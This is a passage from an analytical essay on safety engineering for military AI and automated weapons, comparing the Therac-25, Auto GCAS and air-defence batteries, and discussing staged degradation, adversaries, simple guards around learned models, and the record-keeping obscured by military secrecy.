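Radiotherapy is a poor model for combat in one respect, because a clinic can switch off the beam and treat the patient another day, whereas a missile battery that holds fire may let a missile through. Aircraft are a better comparison because they can't stop in mid-air. Auto GCAS instead moves the aircraft onto a safer path, but that path is safer only with respect to the ground. Over a battlefield, a sudden climb could expose the aircraft to enemy missiles.

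One reply is to design systems that degrade in steps. Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026), in *Software-Defined Defence*, propose software that monitors itself while running and reduces what it does as parts fail. An air-defence battery might follow rules like these, which are invented for illustration:

| What still works | What the battery may engage automatically | What a person must approve |
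|---|---|---|
| Everything | Ballistic missiles | Anything that flies like an aircraft |
| IFF has failed | Ballistic missiles that two radars have tracked | The same, after a call to air traffic controllers |
| IFF and outside links have failed | Ballistic missiles heading for the defended site | Aircraft, and only if they attack |

Following the last row would probably have spared the RAF Tornado in 2003, since the battery was cut off and its target was flying at an aircraft's speed. It would also let a slow cruise missile get closer than the first row would. Commanders would still have to choose between the two kinds of error, but they could do so in advance for each kind of fault.

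Sofia and colleagues work at fortiss, a Munich research institute that offers its services for this work, and they acknowledge how much remains unproven. They argue that civilian methods can meet equally demanding standards, and that engineers still need to establish what to add, test or harden for conditions civilian developers never had to anticipate.

### Enemies and unwritten specifications

An enemy is the most important of those conditions. The probabilities for sensors assume that faults arrive at random, but an enemy looks for the fault and uses it. The counter on the Therac-25 skipped its check on one pass in 256. The computer started its tasks ten times a second, so this would have happened about once every 26 seconds. The operator at Yakima hit such a moment by bad luck, but somebody who knew about the gap could have waited for it and succeeded every time.

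Auto GCAS has an easier task than software that faces an enemy, because terrain doesn't adapt to defeat it. But it relies on satellite positioning, so false signals could in principle make it compare the aircraft's path with the wrong part of the map. An enemy could also exploit a system that degrades in steps. If they knew the rules above, they might jam the battery's IFF and radio links to force it into the last row, then attack with cruise missiles.

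Sofia and colleagues want adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system fail, to begin by 2027, and trials under realistic conditions by 2030. Combining different kinds of sensor also helps, because a trick that fools a camera may not fool a radar. Neither remedy produces a failure rate that commanders can rely on for years, because the enemy will keep looking for weaknesses after the tests end.

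Leveson writes that almost all software-related accidents come from flawed requirements rather than coding mistakes. Engineers could at least have written a complete requirement for the Therac-25's turntable, which had three positions and a short list of safe combinations. Learned models are harder to specify. Nobody can write down every way a school might look from the air, so a tester can't check an image classifier against a full specification.

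The usual answer is to leave the model as it is and put a simple guard around it. Auto GCAS guards a pilot this way, using only the aircraft's position, its movement and a map, with no information about what the pilot intends. A guard on a targeting system could similarly block any strike close to a listed school, whatever label the classifier had given the building. The guard must not rely on that label, or it would have the same flaw as the Therac-25. Its map would also be less reliable than the terrain map Auto GCAS uses, because buildings change use, as the one at Minab did.

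### Secrecy and the missing records

Daily Planet summarises Sullivan's argument, published on the legal site Lawfare, that military AI is an "abnormal" technology. Civilian products that fail face public scrutiny and lawsuits, while classification and state-secret privileges shield military ones. He concludes that governments need to impose constraints at the design stage, because scrutiny and lawsuits won't force corrections later.

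The argument is sound, but it makes civilian practice look better than it is. AECL assured the Yakima clinic that there had apparently been no similar injuries, about eight months after an injury in Marietta had led a physicist there to question the company. A government study that Leveson and Turner cite found that the FDA learned of less than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment failures in hospitals. The Therac-25 was corrected mostly because of its users. Hospital physicists reproduced the fault, compared notes and pressed the manufacturer for hardware changes, and the FDA had the power to declare the machine defective. Soldiers with a classified system can rarely compare notes so freely across units, and they have no regulator to appeal to.

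Armed forces can, however, keep safety information from the public and still give it to users. In 1993 Leveson and Turner considered the US Air Force's programme for informing users one of the most extensive. Companies that built space systems for the Air Force had to give operators a report on the hazards, the safety tests and every earlier safety-related failure, and keep it up to date throughout the system's life. Requiring the same for targeting software would reveal nothing to an enemy if the reports stayed classified.

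Getting Auto GCAS approved depended on good records. The system worked by the early 1990s, but the Air Force halted the programme because of a flawed study. In 2003 Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, found that the study had counted accidents without the flying hours needed to turn them into rates. After adding the hours, he showed that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft occurred because pilots reacted too late or were incapacitated, and the Air Force approved the system. Nobody can yet calculate such rates for AI-assisted strikes because the US military, by its own account, can't always tell which strikes used the software.
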